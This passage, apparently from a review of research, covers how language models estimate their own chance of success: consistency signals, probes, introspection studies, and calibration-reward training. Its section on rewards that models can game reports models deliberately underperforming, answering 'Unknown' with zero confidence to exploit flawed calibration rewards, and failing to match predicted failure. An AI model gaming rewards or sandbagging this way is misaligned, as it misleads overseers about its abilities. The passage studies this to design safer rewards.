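In their fourth study, Kruger and Dunning gave some participants a short lesson on the kind of logic problem they had just attempted, then asked them to look over their answers again. The weakest participants sharply reduced their estimates of how many they had got right, although nobody had told them their scores. People can therefore correct a self-assessment without feedback on the attempt if they learn how to check their work. This works for logic, as it did for multiplication in the last section, but not for a fact such as the year a minor composer died.

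More skill doesn't entirely remove overconfidence. The John Templeton Foundation describes a study in which Han and Dunning tested experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall than non-experts and more confident in their correct answers, but they were at least as confident as non-experts when they were wrong.

### Confidence as self-consistency

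People may also be confident because their impressions agree, which has no direct connection with being right. Koriat (2011), in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, models confidence as something like an informal statistical test. A person choosing between two options draws on a sample of impressions and becomes more confident the more consistently those impressions favour one option. Confidence is higher if six out of seven impressions agree than if four do.

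Confidence is usually a good guide to accuracy, because most people's impressions favour the right answer on most questions. It misleads when those impressions share an error. When asked whether Reno or Los Angeles is farther west, many people remember that California lies west of Nevada and confidently choose Los Angeles, but Reno is farther west. Koriat's model fitted people's confidence on questions of general knowledge, social attitudes and perception.

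Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, tested the idea by biasing what people saw. One experiment used adaptation, in which looking at one pattern for a while changes how the next one appears. The other changed how often different stimuli occurred.

Suppose adaptation makes a vertical line look tilted two degrees to the left. If an observer's confidence followed accuracy, they would still be least sure about lines close to true vertical, where mistakes are easiest to make. If it followed self-consistency, they would be least sure about a line tilted two degrees to the right, because that line now looks vertical and could get either response, and they would call a truly vertical line "left" with some confidence.

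The results fitted the self-consistency account. Confidence moved with the biased reports, whichever way the experimenters had produced the bias, and Caziot and Mamassian describe observers as "oblivious" to how biased their perceptions were. They conclude that confidence estimates a decision's reliability, meaning whether the observer would make it again. Output consistency in language models has the same limitation, since a model can repeat a wrong answer every time. Observers and models can't find a constant bias by repeating the judgement. They need an independent measurement, such as a plumb line held beside the tilted line.

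## Signals inside the model that track success

The way a model processes a question before answering may differ between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong, even on topics where nobody ever corrected it. Researchers have found several such differences. How useful they are for self-assessment depends on whether they also predict success on new topics and whether the model can use them when it reports its confidence.

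### Output consistency

The simplest signal is how strongly a model favours one answer when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. Suppose a question has n possible answers and the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ. The spread of its answers is the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and log n if it gives all n answers equally often. Output consistency turns this into a score from 0 to 1:

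output consistency = 1 − H / log n.

A model that divides its answers among four options in the proportions 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 has a consistency of 0.16.

Consistency usually predicts success because right answers tend to be the same, while wrong answers vary. If a model has read the name of a capital city in thousands of documents, it gives that name nearly all the probability. If it has read almost nothing about a small town's mayor, many names are about equally plausible. In arithmetic, correct calculations all produce the same number, while mistakes produce many different ones. A model can therefore have this signal on a topic where it never received feedback.

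Consistency fails as a signal when the model makes the same mistake every time. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, then, using natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.168 and log 4 is about 1.386, so the consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or about 0.88. The model's expected accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. The consistency is 0.88 in both cases, so by the two-agent argument, a confidence report based only on consistency must be off by at least 0.48 in one of them. People who confidently place Los Angeles west of Reno make this kind of error, and so does a model whose only source for a composer's death contains a misprint.

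Consistency is also harder to define for open-ended work. "4 June" and "June 4th" are the same answer, so someone has to decide which responses count as equal before calculating the entropy. Two runs of a payroll migration will never produce identical logs, though a tester could compare the finished databases. But if the agent misread the same column both times, the matching databases would both be wrong.

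### Recognising a name

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a more specific signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to a recognisable idea, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

Researchers found a group of features that favour declining to answer and are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features, for known people and known answers, which suppress the refusal features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the refusal features became less active and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the refusal features stayed active and the model declined. When they artificially activated the "known answer"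 features while asking about Batkin, the model named a sport. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features affect whether the model answers.

The circuit fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It could not recall which papers were his, but recognising his name had apparently suppressed the refusal. The signal reflects familiarity with a person, which usually but not always comes with knowing facts about them. A payroll agent could make the same error with a well-known database product whose newest version works differently, because it would recognise the name and not hesitate over the commands.

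The circuit shows how a signal can work beyond the topics that training corrected. A model learns which names are common from ordinary text, so if it has learned to decline questions about unfamiliar names, it can decline one about a name that no grader ever used. But the evidence for the circuit comes from just a few prompts to one model, and the researchers report that their tracing method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

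### Training a probe

Researchers can also search for a signal without knowing what it looks like. When a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the probe by adjusting the weights so that the total is high before the model succeeds and low before it fails.

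Suppose a layer has only two activations, a and b, and training the probe produces the score 2a − b. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts this score into a probability of success. A question that produces a = 1.5 and b = 1 scores 2, or an 88% chance of success, while one that produces a = 0.2 and b = 1.4 scores −1, or 27%. A real layer has thousands of activations, and a probe with that many weights can fit chance patterns in its training data, so researchers penalise large weights and test the probe on questions that were not in that data.

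Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes of this kind on mathematics and programming problems. They had each model answer the problems, graded the answers and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The probes therefore predict what an ideal statement of confidence made before answering would express. For the main mathematics set, they used 6,000 problems to train each probe, 1,500 to choose the best layer and position, and 5,000 to test it.

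For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.84 over three sets of mathematics problems. A predictor based on the words in the problem scored 0.64, and one based on its length scored 0.61. But for a general-purpose model of the same size, problem length predicted success better than the linear probe did, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.68. On programming problems, the linear probes scored between 0.67 and 0.91, but word-based predictors scored as high as 0.86.

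The probes did worse when the model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort on mathematics problems. They counted a problem as solved if the most common of five answers was right.

| Reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| AUROC, linear probe | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
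| AUROC, small neural network as probe | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The decline may occur because a long chain of reasoning gives the model many chances to make or fix a mistake after the probe has made its prediction. The partial recovery with a small neural network suggests that some of the information is still there, but that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, can no longer extract it. But when the same researchers predicted success rates instead of single outcomes, the neural network did worse than the linear probe at high reasoning effort.

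A probe can also use the answer itself. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a system that estimates how likely a model's response is to be correct once the response is complete. Gnosis uses the model's activations over the whole question and response, and its attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on every other. It adds about 5 million parameters and leaves the model unchanged.

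The table compares its AUROC on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with that of two alternatives. One is the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is closely related to output consistency but needs only one response. The other is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an outside judge.

| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B Thinking | Qwen3 4B Instruct | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnosis | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
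| Token entropy | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

For these four models, Gnosis scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on competition mathematics and between 0.74 and 0.82 on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions. It ranked answers better than token entropy in every case on TriviaQA, so the activations contain information about correctness that the output probabilities miss. The comparison with Gemini is harder to interpret because Gemini is far larger and can often judge a trivia answer by knowing the right one, as it may have done with the smallest model's answers.

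### Beyond the probe's own training

Training a probe requires feedback even if the model itself never received any correction, because someone has to grade thousands of the model's attempts. Where nobody can grade attempts, the probe has to be trained on attempts from a region where someone can.

There is little evidence on whether probes transfer between domains. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained and tested within each domain and say they did not study transfer, such as from mathematics to code. Their closest test used 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They kept these problems out of training, but the problems closely resemble those from earlier years of the competition.

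They also describe a simpler method from Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), which subtracts the average activations before failures from the average before successes to get a direction that should indicate correctness. This direction predicted success well on new factual questions but poorly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was about 0.6 to 0.7. The signal for whether a model can recall a fact may differ from the signal for whether it will calculate correctly. If so, a probe trained on trivia would be a poor guide to a payroll migration, which requires both.

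Transfer between models is more encouraging. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and applied it without further training to the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model. Its AUROC was 0.93 on mathematics, 0.86 on trivia and 0.81 on academic questions, compared with 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82 for a version trained on the larger model. Errors therefore leave similar traces in closely related models. This would help a developer who has graded answers from an old model but not from its successor, though not in subjects where neither model's answers have been graded.

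### The model's own prospects or the difficulty of the task

Most models fail at hard tasks, so a probe could achieve a high AUROC by detecting how hard a task looks, without finding anything specific to the model.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can score well using task difficulty alone. In one example, an agent made ten attempts at each of two programming tasks, solving one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the easier task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the harder one 90%, using no information about the individual attempts. Its AUROC across all 20 attempts is 0.90, but among attempts at the same task it is exactly 0.5, because they all get the same score.

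The same thing happened across 80,036 recorded runs of a programming agent. A predictor that knew only how often each model failed at each task scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks. Over 99.9% of the comparisons behind the overall score were between runs of different tasks or different models, so that score barely measures whether a predictor can tell a good run from a bad one when the task and model are the same.

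To see whether activations contain such information, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that had each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. They took activations after one, three, five and ten of the agent's turns. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. There were enough Laguna data to make a true value above about 0.55 unlikely. However, the software repository the agent was working on could be identified almost perfectly from the activations, and such information helps a probe estimate difficulty.

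This result is evidence against using early probes to monitor a run, but much weaker evidence against using them to estimate the chance of success beforehand. Even a perfect advance estimate would have a within-task AUROC of 0.5, because it would equal the model's expected accuracy on the task, which is the same for every attempt.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about monitoring. They trained probes on three small models playing a crafting game and shopping on a simulated website, and found that activations from the first round predicted eventual failure. Stopping unpromising runs cut the generated text by up to 60% while preserving about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. They tested each probe only on tasks outside its training data, so it could not have memorised those tasks. The probes may still have recognised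 which tasks were hard, because the scores are based on comparing runs of different tasks. The saving is real even if that is all they did, because giving up on hard tasks also saves work.

Information about a particular run's outcome did appear later, mostly in weaker agents. In runs that lasted at least ten turns, predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour improved from a within-task AUROC of 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. In another collection, covering 17 models, the figure was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues caution that these models differ in more than ability. But if the pattern holds, the failures of more capable agents will be harder to spot during a run.

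Separating a model's own chance of success from a task's general difficulty requires comparing the model with other models or with people. Most of the variation in success reflects general difficulty. In the collection with 17 models, a task's subject and difficulty tier predicted success with an AUROC of 0.826, while the model's identity gave only 0.568. Using both gave 0.845. Laguna's success rates on the 500 programming tasks correlated with Qwen's at 0.86. An agent that knew only how hard each task was for AI agents in general could therefore predict most of its own results.

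Lugoloobi and colleagues studied about 4,000 competition problems that secondary school students had also attempted. They used one probe to predict how hard the students found each problem and another to predict the model's own success rate from the same activations. The predictions for students correlated with the true values at 0.83 to 0.87, while those for the model correlated at only 0.40 to 0.64. The activations thus represented how hard problems are for people much more clearly than how hard they are for the model.

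For gpt-oss-20b, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty ratings did at every level of reasoning effort, even though it relied on the weaker representation. Human difficulty therefore cannot fully explain the probe's predictions. The probe may be responding to this model's particular weaknesses or to difficulties that language models share, such as counting letters. A stricter test would check whether each model's probe predicts that model's outcome on problems that one model solves and a similar model does not.

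The distinction matters at the limits of a model's abilities where feedback never corrected it. A sense of general difficulty may transfer well to new topics, because long, technical questions look hard in any subject. But it will make the model overconfident on tasks that it can't do and people can.

### From a signal to a report

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about success, but not that the model uses it. A model might give 90% confidence for every answer even when a probe separates its right answers from its wrong ones quite well. For the information to affect the model's stated confidence, later layers have to carry it to the output, and ordinary training on right answers doesn't require this.

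*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) describes a clear case of a signal inside a model that did not reach its written answers. The researchers inserted the activation pattern for a concept into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then asked the model whether it detected anything. The model wrote that it did not, but the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into the words they would favour if processing stopped there, showed clear signs of detection. These signs faded in the final layers.

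Adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection in AI could work raised the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's weights did not change. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that a signal is absent, and a developer who asks about confidence in only one way may underestimate what the model could report. Feedback on stated confidence can also connect a signal to a report, and it can teach a model to rely on one signal and ignore others.

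### The dispute over introspection

Researchers disagree about whether language models can report on their own internal states. Much of the disagreement is about what would count as evidence, because a model trained on many descriptions of thinking can produce a convincing report without using any information about its own states.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character of the response, and compared them with other models trained to predict the same answers. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour better than the old, although they had not trained it to predict its new answers.

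*LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a summary of this work, defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from the training data. The models did poorly when the prediction required reasoning over a long output, such as a story. Training on self-prediction also failed to improve related abilities, including coordination with copies of the same model. Even the successes were in predicting what a model will say, which Ackerman's two games suggest is a different skill from predicting whether the answer is right.

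Researchers also disagree about which outside observer a model should be compared with. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. A model can guess from its own erratic text that the temperature is high, but so can anyone else who reads the text. The models seemed to introspect under a looser definition but failed to under this one.

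Lindsey (2026) tried to settle the matter in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in late 2025, by controlling the internal state directly. In this method, called concept injection, the experimenter finds the activation pattern that represents a concept, such as bread, and adds it to the model's activations while the model does something unrelated. The experimenter then asks the model about its internal state, and knows the correct answer from having put the concept there.

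Some models noticed and named the injected concept in some tests. Some could also tell their own words from words the experimenter had inserted into their response, using a record of what they had intended to write. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, though results also depended on each model's post-training. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

One objection is that an injection can change a model's answers without the model detecting anything. If adding any strong pattern makes a model more likely to say "yes" to every question, it will also be more likely to say "yes" when asked whether it notices an injected thought, and will seem to have detected one. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that this general shift toward "yes" fully explained the apparent success of the small model Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no questions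 about injection.

Asking which concept was injected makes this explanation less likely, because a bias towards "yes" doesn't help a model choose among nine concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured how much information the model's answers gave about the injected concept and found 0.61 bits, or 1.05 bits with the informative prompt. Perfectly identifying one of nine equally likely concepts would take about 3.17 bits, so the higher figure is about a third of the maximum. Even a correct answer is not conclusive, because injecting a pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in whatever the model writes next, including a guess about its own state.

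Detecting an injected concept also differs from self-assessment. A model could detect an injected thought about bread without knowing whether its tax advice is sound. A more direct experiment would alter the activations that a success probe relies on and see whether the model's stated confidence changed. The name-recognition study came closer to this, since switching on the "known answer" features changed whether the model attempted an answer, but the researchers were studying the model's behaviour rather than what it said about itself.

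In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed the first year of work on concept injection and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how often models deny having internal states because they identify as AI systems, which could hide a real ability, and tested several explanations that do not involve introspection. He calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other factors account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. He still considers the question open. The most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect, and he argues that researchers with access to them now have to show that those models are different.

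## Training a model to predict its own success

Feedback on a model's stated confidence can teach it to use its internal signals when it states that confidence, but only on topics where someone grades the answers. Whether the model can judge its abilities on uncorrected topics depends on how this training changes its confidence on questions unlike the graded ones.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They had a model answer each question many times and graded the answers. They added a separate output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, what fraction of those answers were right. If 20 of 30 answers were right, the best prediction would be two thirds.

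The models predicted P(IK) well on the kinds of question they were trained on. On new kinds of task, the predictions were still partly informative but less well calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint for solving a mathematics problem, so it depended on more than how hard the question looked.

### Two signals behind trained confidence

Yax and colleagues studied what a model learns from this kind of training. They used ten open-weight models, nine with 3 to 9 billion parameters and one, Microsoft's phi-4, with about 14 billion. The questions were multiple choice, and they withheld whole topics from training.

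| Question set | Options | Some training topics | Withheld topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4 or 10 | Biology, law, physics | Computer science, history, philosophy |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 4 | Anatomy, surgery, pharmacology | Ophthalmology, physiology, skin |
| Arithmetic | 4 or 10 | Addition, subtraction, multiplication by longer numbers | Multiplication by a single digit |

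There are five variants if the four-option and ten-option versions are counted separately. The models chose an option without first writing out their reasoning, so a model's expected accuracy on a question was the probability it assigned to the correct option.

The researchers then trained a copy of each model to predict that number before answering. They added a small set of trainable weights to the copy, attached a linear probe to its last layer, and trained both to reduce the squared error of the predictions. This training left the copy unable to answer questions, so it served only as a predictor, and the original model still had to answer them.

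Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the withheld topics was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. After training, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, and they improved for every model and every question set.

The predictions matched accuracy better in some cases than in others. On the withheld medical topics, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with output consistency, a measure of how concentrated the model's answers are. The model's confidence was about right on questions it usually got right, slightly too low on questions where its accuracy was middling, and far too high on many questions it almost always got wrong.

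The model's trained confidence never fell below 25%, the success rate of guessing among four options, even on the many questions where its accuracy was near zero. A predictor that relies on how consistent the model's answers are would behave this way, because it can detect guessing but not consistent mistakes.

On arithmetic, by contrast, trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation on the withheld multiplications was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Across the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than the correlation with consistency on arithmetic, and 0.12 lower on the academic and medical questions.

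One explanation is that the withheld multiplications closely resembled the training questions, while ophthalmology differs more from surgery. To test this, Yax and colleagues evaluated every trained model on all five variants. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on academic and medical ones. In models trained on academic or medical questions, confidence followed consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. Confidence therefore followed accuracy only on arithmetic questions, and only when the model had trained on similar ones.

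The order in which the two patterns appeared supports this explanation. Early in training on academic or medical questions, confidence followed consistency on both training and withheld questions. With more training, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the withheld ones. The model had learned how well it did on particular questions.

#### Distance from the training questions

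Yax and colleagues also measured how far each withheld question was from the training questions. A separate model converted every question into a list of 1,024 numbers, giving similar lists to questions with similar meanings. They then averaged each withheld question's distance to its 100 nearest training questions.

For each withheld question, they then measured how far the trained confidence was from the accuracy and from the consistency, and subtracted the second distance from the first. If the confidence is 0.6, the accuracy 0.4 and the consistency 0.5, the distances are 0.2 and 0.1, and the difference is 0.1. A positive difference means that the confidence was closer to the consistency, and a negative one that it was closer to the accuracy.

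They calculated this difference for 38,581 questions, once for each of the five training sets, after averaging over the ten models and five training runs. The difference increased with distance. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounted for about a quarter of the variation (0.49² ≈ 0.24). Some of that may reflect differences between subjects, since 24,000 of the questions were arithmetic.

Consistency may be easy to read at the end of the network, where the model is about to produce its answer, so the researchers retrained everything with the probe halfway through. Confidence still followed consistency, but its tendency to follow accuracy more closely on arithmetic mostly disappeared. The correlation between distance and the error difference fell to 0.07, and the overall correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Following consistency therefore does not require a probe near the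 output, but knowledge of performance on familiar questions seems to need the later layers.

Yax and colleagues describe consistency as a first-person signal, because it comes from the model's own state, and learned accuracy as a third-person signal, because an outside observer could learn it from the same results. The consistency signal is available for any question, which would explain why it transfers.

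#### Limits of the experiment

The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, and the models are small and compressed to 4 bits per parameter. A larger model that can work through a problem might detect errors that these models could not. Measuring distance with a different model might also change the results.

The results before and after training were also measured differently. Before training, the models wrote a percentage, and afterwards the researchers read a probe. The rise from 0.04 to 0.73 therefore reflects both the training and the switch from written answers to a probe. The later comparisons between accuracy and consistency avoid this problem because they all use trained probes.

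Another limitation is that the researchers chose withheld topics on which the models' average accuracy was close to their accuracy on the training topics. This makes the comparison of signals fairer, but it doesn't show what would happen on a topic where the model does much worse than in training. Correlation wouldn't reveal whether the predictions there were all too high by the same amount, because subtracting 30 percentage points from every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

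### Rewards for honest confidence

A model can also learn to state its confidence in words while it learns the task. In Damani and colleagues' version, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

To see why honest confidence earns the most, suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The average reward is

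p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best to report its confidence honestly. An honest model's expected reward is p², which increases with p, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

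Damani and colleagues also tested the trained models on subjects they had not been trained on. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) later repeated the mathematics training as a baseline for its own method and used a different selection of tests. The table gives expected calibration error followed by AUROC, averaged over tests outside the training subject. All three rows use Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

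| Training and source | Untrained | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues | 0.40 / 0.54 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.21 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics, Damani and colleagues | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.60 |
| Mathematics, Lee and Lee | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.54 |

RLCR roughly halved calibration error on subjects where the model had received no feedback on its stated confidence during this training. Its effect on AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, varied much more. Lee and Lee found almost no improvement after training on mathematics, while Damani and colleagues found a large one after training on HotpotQA. In the HotpotQA experiment, the researchers had removed some of the source passages the model needed, which may have taught it to check whether information was missing.

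A model that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25, because its squared error is 0.25 whether its answer is right or wrong. Both studies report a score of 0.28 outside mathematics after RLCR training on mathematics, which is worse than always stating 50%. After training on HotpotQA, the score was 0.21, which is better.

Damani and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from having the model write about its uncertainty before stating a number. Without this analysis, the calibration error of the HotpotQA-trained model on other subjects rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers reduced its error from 0.46 to 0.39. The calibration reward therefore mattered more than the analysis.

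A separate classifier that read the finished answers did worse than RLCR outside the training subject, with an error of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may benefit from using the same internal representations to solve problems and to judge them. Having to keep adapting its confidence as its ability changes during training may also help the model.

An average over several subjects can hide poor judgement in each. The model trained only on right answers almost always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%. It appeared well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, because it was right about 90% of the time. Stating similar confidence on harder sets made it badly overconfident there.

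Even after RLCR, the models were highly confident in conflicting answers. If only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA, but were often above 1 on other subjects. Like the consistency tests described earlier, this check needs no answer key.

An earlier section described a variant of RLCR that first imitated 500 worked examples and lost accuracy outside mathematics. Forgetting seemed a possible cause, but Damani and colleagues found that the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one instruction raised its accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit.

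### Rewards that models can game

A small change to the reward can make deliberate failure profitable. Suppose the designers care more about calibration and multiply the squared penalty by k. An honest model then earns

p − kp(1 − p)

on average. With k = 2 and p = 0.3, this is 0.3 − 0.42, or −0.12. The model could instead give an answer it knows to be wrong, state zero confidence and earn exactly 0. With k = 2 this is the better choice whenever p is below one half.

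Tan and colleagues prove a test for whether a reward has this flaw. If honest confidence is already optimal, the reward avoids it as long as a right answer with near-zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. Under the squared penalty, the right answer earns 1 − k and the wrong one earns 0, so k can be at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest value that passes the test.

A logarithmic penalty fails the test because it grows without limit as the stated confidence in a right answer approaches zero. If the penalty has a weight of 1, a model earns more reward by failing deliberately than by trying whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Rewards for calibration alone also fail the test, as explained in the first section.

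Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, under these rewards. The table compares accuracy on the hardest questions in three sets under each reward, including the k = 2 reward discussed earlier.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA with passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 32% | 42% | 21% |
| Squared penalty, k = 1 | 31% | 40% | 20% |
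| Squared penalty, k = 2 | 32% | 0% | 10% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Squared penalty, no reward for right answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The safe reward reduced accuracy only slightly. Under the unsafe rewards, models sometimes exploited a loophole by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, and their accuracy collapsed, though the BigMath results show that this does not always happen. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with a logarithmic penalty. On a toy task, where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution, it gave an invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy fell to zero. On HotpotQA, its accuracy was still 59.5%.

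Limiting the range of confidence can prevent gaming. Tan and colleagues found no sign of it when they reduced the weight of the logarithmic penalty enough to make it safe for any confidence above about 0.5%.

A model can game this training by predicting that it will fail and then failing. Its predictions become accurate because its performance drops to match them. Calibration scores alone would show an improvement, so testers also have to check that the model can still do what it could do before.

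### Training a model to hand over tasks

The payroll agent from the first section has to choose between doing a job and passing it on. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to make this choice before attempting a question. They used six models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers tested what a model could do by having it attempt each question five times. A mathematics problem counted as within its ability if at least one attempt was right. A multiple-choice science question required at least three right answers, because guessing succeeds more often on multiple-choice questions.

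Untrained models attempted far too many problems. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B chose to attempt essentially all of 722 Python problems, although a single attempt succeeded only 56% and 68% of the time, respectively.

The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three kinds of supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote an explanation and a decision, then received a reward of +1 if the decision matched its earlier results or −1 if it did not. In fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the correct decision alone, an explanation from its own earlier version followed by the decision, or an explanation from a stronger model followed by the decision.

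The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for identifying questions the model can do and one for identifying questions it can't. A perfect score is 1, and a model that attempts everything can't exceed 0.5.

| Training | Macro F1 | Problem-solving ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Imitating the decision alone | 0.41 | 13% |
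| Imitating its own explanation and decision | 0.65 | 95% |
| Imitating a stronger model's explanation and decision | 0.64 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% |

Training the model only to imitate correct decisions damaged the skill that those decisions described. The decisions were based on the original model's ability, so the model learned to describe an ability it was losing. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues could see this because they tested every model's ability again after training. If they had compared the trained model's decisions only with the original model's results, the training would have looked more successful.

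Reinforcement learning kept about 100% of average performance and usually gave the best decisions. An exception was Qwen3-14B on science, where it scored 0.57, while imitating the model's own explanations scored 0.61.

#### Transfer to other subjects

Some of the improvement transferred between subjects. After reinforcement learning on science alone, the two smallest Qwen3 models scored 0.79 and 0.78 on mathematics, close to the 0.80 they reached after training on mathematics. Training on mathematics transferred less well to science, where the models scored 0.63 and 0.51. On the Python problems, training on mathematics or science raised the score from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for the smaller model and from 0.41 to as much as 0.63 for the larger one.

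Part of the skill is recognising which kinds of question are hard. The mathematics tests ranged from school problems to competition problems, so a model could do well by attempting the school set and handing over the competition set. When the researchers shuffled each model's decisions within each set, the scores fell by only 3 to 10 percentage points. The models could judge individual questions to some extent, but much of their score came from telling the sets apart.

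The models' decisions also appeared to reflect their own particular abilities. On the Python problems, the researchers compared each model's decisions with its own success rate and with that of an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B. When they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success. When they controlled for the model's own success rate instead, the correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09.

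This is evidence that training teaches more than general difficulty. But a single comparison model is an imperfect measure of general difficulty. If some problems are hard for Qwen models and for most other models but not for OLMoE, the analysis counts knowing that they are hard as self-knowledge. A comparison with several models of similar ability would be more convincing.

### How the results fit together

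Yax and colleagues found that a model's knowledge of its own accuracy extends only to questions similar to those used in training, while the other studies report improvement on new subjects. These findings are compatible if training mainly teaches a model to lower its confidence and to use the consistency of its outputs as a sign of accuracy. Average calibration could then improve on new topics even though the model still fails to detect errors it makes consistently. This is an inference from the studies together, and none tested it directly.

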